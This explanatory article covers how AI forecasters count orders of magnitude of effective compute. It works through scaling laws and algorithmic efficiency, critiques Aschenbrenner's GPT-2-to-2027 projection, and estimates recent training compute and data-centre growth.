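# Counting orders of magnitude of effective compute in AI forecasting

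## What effective compute means and how its growth is counted

Effective compute is the amount of calculation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, multiplied by the factor by which training methods have improved since some reference date. Both numbers have grown so fast that analysts count their growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two OOMs and a threefold increase is about half of one.

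Some forecasters use this count to predict AI progress. They add up the OOMs they expect from larger training runs and better methods, sometimes including gains from the later steps that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. To estimate what the total would bring, they look at what earlier increases of the same size brought. In the best-known example, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expected about five more OOMs between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the end of 2027.

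### Training compute and scaling laws

A language model is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each about a word or less, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Physical compute, written C, is the number of FLOP the developer uses for training.

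*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for training compute, C. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens of text. With 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, C is about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

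The same paper is the main reason why anyone treats C as a guide to capability. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and recorded the loss of each, a measure of how badly it predicts text. (Technically, the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token.) Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, over eight OOMs. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law, and a common form of it is

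L(C) = a·Cᵇ + c

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and the negative exponent b sets how fast the loss falls. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Kaplan and colleagues left c out and found b to be about −0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or 0.89, which is an 11% drop. Each further tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by the same 11%, which is why it makes sense to count compute in factors of ten.

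OpenAI tested how well the curve predicts loss outside the range it was fitted to. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the formula above to much smaller models, some with only a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. This is good evidence for extrapolating loss across several OOMs when the method stays the same, though it comes from the company's own account and concerns loss, not usefulness.

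The formula's constants vary more from fit to fit than its shape does. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted it to small models built on the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and got an exponent of −0.093 with c set at 1.9. They list other fits, with exponents as steep as −0.154, that used different training text and split it into tokens differently.

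A scaling law also applies only to compute that the developer uses well. The same C can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. To check, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests, an improvement that a count of FLOP would not show because both models used the same amount of physical compute.

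### Putting a number on better methods

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a given capability needs, and it is what changed between Gopher and Chinchilla. The term covers better data and training recipes as well as better algorithms.

To express an improvement as a number, researchers ask how much more compute the old method would have needed to do as well. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. They had in mind techniques that developers apply after the main training run, but the recipe works for any change:

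1. Train a model with compute C and the old method, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the improvement, and measure its performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the second model.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If C′ is five times C, the gain is 5. C′ is hard to estimate because developers rarely train an outdated model at a much larger scale. Davidson and colleagues used others' published results and often had to settle for a lower bound. Another way to estimate C′ is to use a scaling law. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used one to calculate that switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the leading models of the time.

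Effective compute puts the two quantities together:

E = A × C

C is physical compute, and A is the compute-equivalent gain of today's method over a reference method. For the reference method, A equals 1, so effective and physical compute are the same. Effective compute, E, is therefore the compute that someone using the reference method would need to get the same result.

Forecasters wanted a unit like effective compute because a FLOP could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012, so counting FLOP alone leaves out part of the progress. In 2020, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compared the correction to adjusting dollars for inflation, although a dollar buys less over time and a FLOP accomplishes more.

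The paper behind that comparison, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), includes an early estimate of growth in effective compute. It combines an earlier finding, that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, with an estimate from image-recognition models that methods became 25 times as efficient over the same years. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Hernandez and Brown defined this as the compute needed to reach 2018 abilities by enlarging 2012 models, with more parameters and data and some tuning but no new ideas. They called the estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper and thought 25 was probably too low.

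### Why factors multiply and OOMs add

Taking the logarithm to base 10 of both sides of the definition gives

log₁₀(E) = log₁₀(A) + log₁₀(C)

A growth factor F is log₁₀(F) OOMs. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so multiplying growth factors is the same as adding their OOMs. Hernandez and Brown report 300,000-fold growth in training compute, which is about 5.5 OOMs, and a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is about 1.4 OOMs. The sum is about 6.9 OOMs, or a factor of 7.5 million.

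In an invented example with rounder numbers, a laboratory trains one model with 10²⁴ FLOP. It trains its next model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much, using a method that is 3 times as efficient. With the first method as the reference, effective compute rises from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 30. The larger run adds 1 OOM and the better method adds 0.48, for a total of about 1.5. With the old method, the laboratory would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train an equally good model.

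Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, not 5. Small differences in OOMs also mean fairly large differences in quantity. For example, a total of 5.3 OOMs is about twice as much as a total of 5.

A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains compute-equivalent gain with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. The old method gives a line that rises to the right. A better method reaches every level of capability with less compute, so its line is the same line shifted to the left, and the size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 3 is a shift of 0.48 OOM.

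The horizontal gap between the lines shows how much less compute a developer needs for the same capability, and the vertical gap shows how much more capability the developer gets from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. The count of OOMs uses the horizontal gap because only compute has a natural unit.

The same result follows from the scaling law, loss = a·Cᵇ + c. If the new method at compute C does as well as the old one at A × C, its loss is a·(A·C)ᵇ + c, which equals (a·Aᵇ)·Cᵇ + c. Only the constant in front changes, while the exponent b and the irreducible loss c stay the same. With an exponent of −0.093, a gain of A = 3 reduces the loss above c by about 10%, for small and large runs alike.

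### Converting between growth rates

Published estimates give growth as a factor per year, OOMs per year, or a doubling time, and two formulas convert between them.

OOMs per year = log₁₀(growth factor per year)

Doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / OOMs per year

A doubling is log₁₀(2), or about 0.301, of an OOM. Dividing the OOMs gained in a year by 0.301 gives the number of doublings that year, and dividing 12 by that number gives the doubling time in months. This is equivalent to dividing 3.61 by the OOMs gained per year.

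Growth of 3x a year is about 0.477 OOM a year, which gives a doubling time of 3.61 / 0.477, or about 7.6 months. Growth of 10x a year is exactly 1 OOM a year, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A doubling time of eight months gives 3.61 / 8, or about 0.45 OOM a year, which is growth of 10 to the power 0.45, or about 2.8x a year. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which means that A doubles in that time. Writers often round the resulting growth rate to 3x a year.

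| Growth per year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Time to gain one OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 30 months |
| 2.8x | 0.45 | 8.0 months | 27 months |
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 12 months |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page lists growth in all three units, and its figures agree with the formulas. It reports that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOM a year, doubling every 5.2 months.

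*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates these rates in hardware terms by applying 3x a year to a training run that needs 10,000 chips in 2022. By 2024, the run would need a ninth as many chips, or about 1,000 of the same type. Rounding 2.8x up to 3x matters little over two years, but over four years it turns a 64-fold gain into an 81-fold one.

Growth rates can be added when they are expressed in OOMs per year, but not when they are expressed as doubling times. If physical compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x, or 1.18 OOMs a year. The separate doubling times are 5.2 and 7.6 months, and the combined one is 3.1 months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a third factor, post-training, which is the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. It estimates that effective compute in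 the main training run grows over 10x a year, then multiplies this by 3x for post-training, based on an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. This gives total growth of over 30x a year, or about 1.5 OOMs.

### What the definition takes for granted

E measures efficiency relative to a reference method, so it has no value until someone chooses that method and keeps it fixed. Hernandez and Brown used the methods of 2012, and Ho and colleagues built a reference year into their equations. The old method must also be able to reach the new level of performance if given enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if it stops improving before then, C′ does not exist and the gain is undefined. Hernandez and Brown saw a milder version of this problem. Simply enlarging an early game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo, which beat professional Go players, might have taken a thousand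 times as much compute or more, and they warned that such comparisons can produce astronomical numbers without much meaning.

Multiplying by a single number A also requires the two lines in the picture to be parallel. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C / f(C) to match what the old method does with C. The formula E = A × C holds when f is constant, but they argue that f grows with scale for some important methods. Epoch AI's post also calls the parallel lines an oversimplification.

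The vertical axis has to be a single scale of capability. Davidson and colleagues define the gain relative to a particular benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a particular family of models. They add that an improvement with a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the compute. Teaching a model to use a calculator can greatly raise its arithmetic score without improving its other abilities, whereas a larger training run tends to improve most abilities together. Using a single value of A for both cases treats them as the same kind of progress.

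## Aschenbrenner's count from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and on to 2027

Aschenbrenner published his forecast in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on controlling future AI systems. He makes the count in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, using three OpenAI language models: GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023). He estimates how much effective compute grew from GPT-2 to GPT-4, projects its growth to the end of 2027, and argues that a similar increase should bring a similar improvement in capability. He thinks this could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

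Aschenbrenner (2024) says in a note at the front of *Situational Awareness* that he drew only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, so outsiders can check most of his inputs. The table gives his full count.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess about 2 |
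| Effective compute (the sum) | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| The sum as a factor | about 30,000x to 1,000,000x | 1,000x to 1,000,000x, best guess 100,000x |
| Unhobbling (outside the sum) | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

A base model is the model a developer has after the main training run, before further training makes it follow instructions. Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" for changes that let people use abilities a base model already has. Examples include training it to follow instructions, giving it access to tools, and allowing more computing time for each answer.

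The ranges add up correctly, with each total running from the sum of the two low ends to the sum of the two high ends. The two best guesses and some of the numbers behind the ranges need closer checking.

### Physical compute up to GPT-4

Aschenbrenner takes his training compute figures from Epoch AI. GPT-2 used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, and he gives a range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵. Dividing each figure by the previous one gives the growth at each step.

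| Step | Growth, recomputed | In OOMs | Aschenbrenner's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 75x | 1.9 | about 2 OOMs |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 27x to 133x | 1.4–2.1 | about 1.5–2 OOMs |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 2,000x to 10,000x | 3.3–4 | 3,000x to 10,000x |

The only mismatch is at the low end of the last row, where his inputs give 2,000x but he writes 3,000x. He probably rounded, since 2 OOMs plus 1.5 OOMs is 3.5 OOMs, or about 3,000x. With the unrounded figure, the low end of the past total would fall only from 4.5 to 4.3 OOMs.

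Growth of 3.5 to 4 OOMs in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is close to 1 OOM a year, about twice the long-run trend of 0.5 OOM a year that *Situational Awareness* gives for leading AI systems. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, when OpenAI went from a smaller experiment to using an entire data centre for one model. A developer can only do that once, and for GPT-4, he writes, OpenAI needed a new and much larger cluster (a set of chips wired together to work on one job). The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about three years, so its 1.5 to 2 OOMs come to 0.5 to 0.7 OOM a year, much closer to the trend.

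He also says that training compute has grown close to five times as fast as Moore's law, the historical trend of improvement in computer chips. He puts Moore's law at 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade. Training compute has grown by half an OOM a year, or 5 OOMs per decade, which is 3.3 to 5 times as fast, so "close to five times" is the top of the range.

### Why past efficiency counts for only 1 to 2 OOMs

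For algorithmic efficiency, Aschenbrenner again uses a trend of about 0.5 OOM a year, which he takes from research on image recognition and language models. GPT-4 came out four years after GPT-2, so the trend gives 2 OOMs. He makes this the top of his range and explains the lower figure in a footnote.

Part of the reason is that GPT-3 was largely an enlarged GPT-2, with very little change in method. Major advances such as the Transformer had come earlier, so the first year or so contributed almost nothing. The other part is that OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run in 2022, so discoveries made between then and the model's release in March 2023 came too late to make that run more efficient. This leaves about two years of progress, from 2020 to 2022, which at 0.5 OOM a year is 1 OOM. *Situational Awareness* calls this a conservative lower bound.

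The correction is sensible, but it shows how little direct evidence supports this part of the count. Both ends of the range come from the same assumed rate, multiplied by two years or by four. Aschenbrenner does list known improvements since GPT-3, such as the better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found, and he tries to infer others from falling prices. He does not add these up to a total for GPT-4, and he couldn't have done so reliably because the leading companies had by then stopped publishing their methods.

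### The projection and its best guess

*Situational Awareness* treats 2 OOMs of physical compute beyond GPT-4 as very likely by the end of 2027 and 3 as plausible. The larger figure would require a cluster costing $100 billion or more. Four more years of efficiency gains at 0.5 OOM a year would add 2 OOMs, with a range of 1 to 3. Aschenbrenner expects improvements to become harder to find but companies to spend much more looking for them. At the high end, he allows for another breakthrough like the Transformer, which he values very roughly at 10x, or 1 OOM.

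Aschenbrenner's estimates of 2 to 3 OOMs from compute and a best guess of 2 from efficiency add up to 4 to 5. His overall best guess is about 5, which requires the 3 OOMs of compute that he calls only plausible. The difference between 4 and 5 OOMs is a factor of ten in effective compute, or about a year of growth at his rates.

Later chapters suggest that he had the higher compute figure in mind. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter, he expects training clusters to be nearly 3 OOMs larger by 2027. A timetable in the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* starts with a GPT-4 cluster in 2022, equivalent to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest cluster then grows tenfold every two years, to about 100,000 chips in 2024, a million in 2026 and 10 million in 2028. On that schedule, the largest cluster at the end of 2027 would be slightly less than 3 OOMs larger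 than the GPT-4 cluster.

The start date accounts for much of the remaining gap. Aschenbrenner describes the projection as covering four years, but the end of 2027 is about 4.8 years after GPT-4's release. If compute and efficiency each grow by 0.5 OOM a year, effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, or about 4.8 OOMs over that period. The total is higher if we count from when OpenAI finished training the model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) points out in *AGI by 2027?* that GPT-4 already existed in August 2022, about 5.4 years before the end of 2027, which gives about 5.4 OOMs. A best guess of 5 is therefore reasonable on Aschenbrenner's assumed rates, even though the components he lists would more naturally give 4.5.

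It is less certain that 5 OOMs would equal the earlier increase. Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he projects a further 3 to 6 by 2027. Growth of less than 4.5 OOMs would be smaller than the increase it is supposed to repeat. At 1 OOM a year from GPT-4's release, growth of 4.5 OOMs would take until autumn 2027 and growth of 6 OOMs until spring 2029, so his date of 2027 is at the early end of what his own figures allow.

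Efficiency, which is harder to measure than physical compute, also makes up a larger share of the forecast than of the past total. Physical compute accounts for about 70% of the past OOMs, taking the middle of each range, but only 60% of a projected total of 3 OOMs of compute and 2 of efficiency.

### Training GPT-4 in a minute

To show how large 5 OOMs would be, Aschenbrenner supposes that GPT-4 took three months to train and says that in 2027 a leading company could train an equally good model in a minute. Three months is about 90 days, or 130,000 minutes. Dividing by 100,000, which is 5 OOMs, gives 1.3 minutes, so the claim follows from his best guess.

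It is very sensitive to that guess, however:

| Growth in effective compute | Time to train a GPT-4-level model |
|---|---|
| 3 OOMs | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 4 OOMs | 13 minutes |
| 5 OOMs | 1.3 minutes |
| 6 OOMs | 8 seconds |

These times also assume that the developer can split the work among any number of chips. In practice, training is a long series of adjustments, each starting from the result of the one before, so adding chips eventually stops making a single run faster. *Situational Awareness* acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that a company might instead train 1,440 such models in a day, which is the same amount of work as training one per minute.

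The calculation also assumes that all growth in physical compute comes from larger or faster clusters. But a developer can raise the total by running a cluster for longer, which would not shorten the time needed to repeat GPT-4's training.

### Unhobbling stays outside the sum

Aschenbrenner begins by proposing to measure all three kinds of progress in units of effective compute, but he later writes that unhobbling is hard to put on the same scale as the other two. He says only that its gains are very large, at least roughly similar in size to those from compute and from efficiency. He describes them as "step-changes" in usefulness and leaves them out of his total of 5 OOMs.

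Readers who miss this sometimes treat unhobbling as a third trend of 0.5 OOM a year, which would add 2 OOMs over four years and bring the total to 7. Aschenbrenner also speculates that letting a model think for 10,000 times as long might be worth 3 OOMs of training compute, if a result from a board game carried over to language models. Adding just this to his best guess of 5 OOMs would bring the total to 8. Because the possible values vary so widely, leaving unhobbling out of the sum was the more careful option.

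Leaving unhobbling out of the count complicates the comparison between past and future, though. Unhobbling contributed to the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, as his table of estimates shows by pairing the 4.5 to 6 OOMs with the change from base model to chatbot. If people judge the improvement by what they could do with each model, some of it came from that change. Another 5 OOMs would then produce a similar improvement only if the next round of unhobbling helped about as much.

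Aschenbrenner expects unhobbling to help a great deal by turning chatbots into agents that can work alone on a project for weeks. His forecast of an AI that can replace a remote worker depends on unhobbling, the one term he doesn't quantify. He accepts that if it falls short, the result could be expert chatbots rather than expert coworkers.

### From five OOMs to a forecast

The count gives an amount of effective compute. To get from there to a prediction about what AI will be able to do, Aschenbrenner needs several further claims. In outline, his argument is:

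1. Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency will each keep growing by about 0.5 OOM a year until the end of 2027.
2. An OOM from better methods is worth as much as an OOM from a larger training run.
3. Each new OOM of effective compute will improve models about as much as earlier ones did.
4. The next five OOMs will therefore bring a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner judges that GPT-2 had the abilities of a preschooler and GPT-4 those of a smart high-school student. He argues that another jump of that size would probably take models past people with PhDs and the best experts in a field.

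He expects growth to continue mostly because compute and efficiency have both grown for a decade or more, and he thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects efficiency gains to stop suddenly. This record is a fair starting point for a forecast of a few years, but it doesn't show how long companies can afford to keep multiplying their spending.

*Situational Awareness* supports its claim of steady improvement by citing a scaling trend that has held for over 15 OOMs of effective compute. Some of that regularity comes from the definition of effective compute, which counts a better method as extra compute on the old curve and so places new models near it. The trend in loss against physical compute is better evidence because nobody adjusts the FLOP count to fit the result, but Kaplan and colleagues observed it over only eight OOMs.

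Aschenbrenner also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's performance on coding problems followed a steady trend over 6 OOMs of compute. This is more relevant to his argument, because solving coding problems is useful in a way that predicting text is not. The trend appears when OpenAI averages the logarithm of the rate at which models solve each problem, and he says finding such trends is usually a matter of choosing the right graph. A well-chosen graph can make progress predictable, but it doesn't show that equal steps along it are equally valuable to someone using the model.

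The scaling law shows why "a jump like the last" is ambiguous. With the exponent of −0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, every five OOMs multiply the loss by 10 to the power −0.25, or 0.56. Two successive jumps of five OOMs therefore each cut the loss by 44%, but a loss that started at 1 falls by 0.44 the first time and by 0.25 the second. We can't infer from either the percentage or the absolute drop whether the second improvement is enough to turn a capable student into a researcher.

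Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, rejects the idea that adding the same number of OOMs again will produce the mind of a top graduate student. He doesn't accept that GPT-4 matched a high-school student, because it did some things far better than a student and failed at others that students find easy. If he is right, more compute could keep improving what models already do well while leaving other weaknesses in place. His examples come from the models of 2024, and newer models may well have fixed some of those weaknesses, but the objection applies to any forecast that treats ability as a single quantity.

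Aschenbrenner makes several of these concessions himself. He calls the comparison between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and says that counting OOMs lets people extrapolate capabilities only roughly. He warns that the error bars are large, that developers could run out of training text, and that the long-running trends might break. He also says progress could be faster than he expects, for example if a simple change let models make good use of much more thinking time.

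The chapter states its forecast more strongly near the end than near the beginning. Aschenbrenner first calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and later writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027". A range of 3 to 6 OOMs supports the first statement much better than the second. This is a good example of Kannegieter's complaint that the essay puts its caveats behind much more definite headlines.

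### What the chart measures

Many people know the forecast from a chart near the start of the chapter, in which a curve rises through GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 towards the end of the decade. The left axis shows effective compute, and the right axis compares AI with people at different stages of education.

Marcus wrote that the double axis "makes no sense, and presupposes its own conclusion". He considered the numbers on the left and their relation to the labels on the right arbitrary, and added that "every data point there is imaginary". Other critics saw the curve as an illustration presented as data, and asked what quantity the OOMs measured, since the essay uses the term when discussing compute, better methods and growing abilities.

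The essay measures both physical compute and algorithmic efficiency in terms of training compute, so the past points on its curve are estimates of a defined quantity. The caption says that the curve combines these two, that the estimates are rough, and that unhobbling is excluded. The range of 1 to 2 OOMs for efficiency makes GPT-4's position uncertain by at least a factor of ten, and everything after GPT-4 is a projection. "Imaginary" is too strong a word for the left axis, but the smooth curve makes these numbers look more precise than they are.

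Marcus's objection is much stronger against the right axis, which has no unit. By Aschenbrenner's count, the step from preschooler to elementary-school student took about 2 OOMs, all from physical compute, and the step to smart high-school student took 2.5 to 4 OOMs, including efficiency. No measurement determines how many more OOMs separate a high-school student from an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner had to decide where on the axis to put the researcher, and that decision determines when the curve reaches that point.

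## Physical training compute: spending, chips and length of runs

Physical compute is the easiest part of Aschenbrenner's forecast to check, because it depends only on how many chips a developer used, how fast they ran and for how long. But the leading companies rarely publish these details, so most figures for recent models are outsiders' estimates.

### Estimating a model's FLOP

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database of AI models, describes two main methods. The first counts operations, using the rule C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. This gives

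6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI likewise puts the model at just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

In this form, the formula applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, N is the number of parameters active for each token. If the developer trains on the same text more than once, D includes the repeats. Companies that keep their methods secret usually publish neither N nor D, so outsiders have to guess both.

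The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Peak speed is the chip's maximum speed, according to its maker. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, typically 30–50% in large training runs. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI reported using roughly 2,500 V100-days, which could mean 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day or 250 chips for ten. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With 30% utilisation, the calculation is

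2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI had to assume the utilisation and that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than 32-bit numbers but faster to calculate with. For another model, MedBERT, unknown details like these could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it can.

For some models, outsiders don't know enough to use either method. Epoch AI then compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows, and estimates how much compute would produce similar scores. This is reasonable for filling gaps in a database, but using the estimates as evidence that more compute improves scores would be circular. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any such analysis.

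The group also grades its estimates. It is 90% confident that its best estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value, and its most speculative within a factor of 31 (1.5 OOMs), in either direction. Its GPT-4 estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is graded speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about OpenAI's hardware and training time. The starting point of Aschenbrenner's forecast is therefore quite uncertain.

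### Money, chips and time

The simplest way to break down the 5x yearly growth in training compute is into growth in spending per training run and growth in computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5x a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of 5.2x a year.

Part of the growth in cost comes from longer runs, since using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5x annual growth in cost by 1.4 gives 2.5x annual growth in spending per month of training, which is roughly proportional to the cost of the chips in use at any one time.

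| Factor | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per month of training | 2.5x | 0.40 | 56% |
| Length of the run | 1.4x | 0.15 | 20% |
| Computation per dollar | 1.49x | 0.17 | 24% |
| All three multiplied | 5.2x | 0.72 | 100% |
| Measured growth in compute | 5x | 0.70 | |

Multiplying the full 3.5x by both 1.49x and 1.4x would give 7.3x, which is too high because it counts longer runs twice.

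The close match in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts usually calculate a run's cost from the same chips and hours they use to estimate its compute. The two trends are therefore not independent, and they also cover different periods. An earlier estimate, that performance per dollar grows 1.35x a year, would give total growth of 4.7x, which is also within Epoch AI's 4x to 6x range for the measured trend.

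Epoch AI also breaks growth down by hardware, estimating that for leading models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69x a year, the length of runs 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. These multiply to 3.6x, less than the 4.17x growth in measured compute, because some models lack data on one or more factors and each trend therefore comes from a different set of models. Using only models with data on all three, Epoch AI gets 4.27x, close to the measured figure. Utilisation may have improved by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI had figures for just 22 models and left it out of the breakdown.

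Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in both breakdowns, although the breakdowns measure different things. The hardware breakdown uses chip speed, but a faster chip may also cost more. Computation per dollar is the right measure for separating better chips from bigger budgets. It grew 1.49x a year, which over four years would have multiplied compute by about 5, or 0.7 OOM, if budgets had stayed flat. Spending grew 3.5x a year, which multiplies compute by 150, or 2.2 OOMs, over the same period.

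Newer chips gain some of their speed by using less precise numbers. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so part of the measured gain in chip performance comes from this change in precision.

Increases in run length can't keep adding to compute growth for much longer. A developer that waits can use better chips and methods, so at some point a run that starts later would overtake one already in progress. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months and expects leading developers to reach that limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x (0.55 OOM) a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

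### Has compute grown by two to three OOMs?

Aschenbrenner's 2 to 3 OOMs of growth in physical compute would take training runs from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to between 2 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027.

The largest published estimates are for two xAI models. Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 25 times GPT-4's compute, or 1.4 OOMs more. Aschenbrenner's range for GPT-4 would put Grok 4 1.1 to 1.8 OOMs above it.

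An increase of 1.4 OOMs in 2.3 years is about 0.6 OOM a year, slightly faster than the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner assumed. Growth of 0.5 to 0.7 OOM a year after Grok 4 would bring the total to between 2.6 and 3.1 OOMs by the end of 2027, so the projection was on course in mid-2025.

Training compute since then is harder to track because nobody appears to have published a well-founded FLOP estimate for any leading model of 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but the same list gave an outdated figure for the largest data centre, so the Grok 4 entry may also have been outdated.

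The best clues concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI said the training run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies the GPUs as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, but mistakenly describes 100,000 server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so a reader who used that figure would overestimate the compute by nearly 2 OOMs.

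Each of these GPUs peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform roughly 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is 1.6 OOMs above GPT-4. Reaching 2 OOMs would take about 230 days, or half as long with 8-bit numbers. The utilisation, training time and number format are all guesses, so Astra could easily be on either side of 2 OOMs.

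There is better evidence about how much computing capacity companies have built. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. *Situational Awareness* forecast that the largest cluster would reach a million in 2026, which was somewhat low. Colossus 2 has 150 times the capacity it listed for the GPT-4 cluster, an increase of 2.2 OOMs. Costs have been close to what Aschenbrenner expected. He thought a cluster 2 OOMs larger than GPT-4's would cost tens of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a site in New Carlisle with 700,000 H100-equivalents at $35 billion.

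A data centre's owner may use only part of its capacity for a training run and the rest for experiments and serving customers. But a single run using all of Colossus 2 at 40% utilisation could reach 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 39 days. An increase of 2 OOMs by the end of 2027 therefore still looks very likely.

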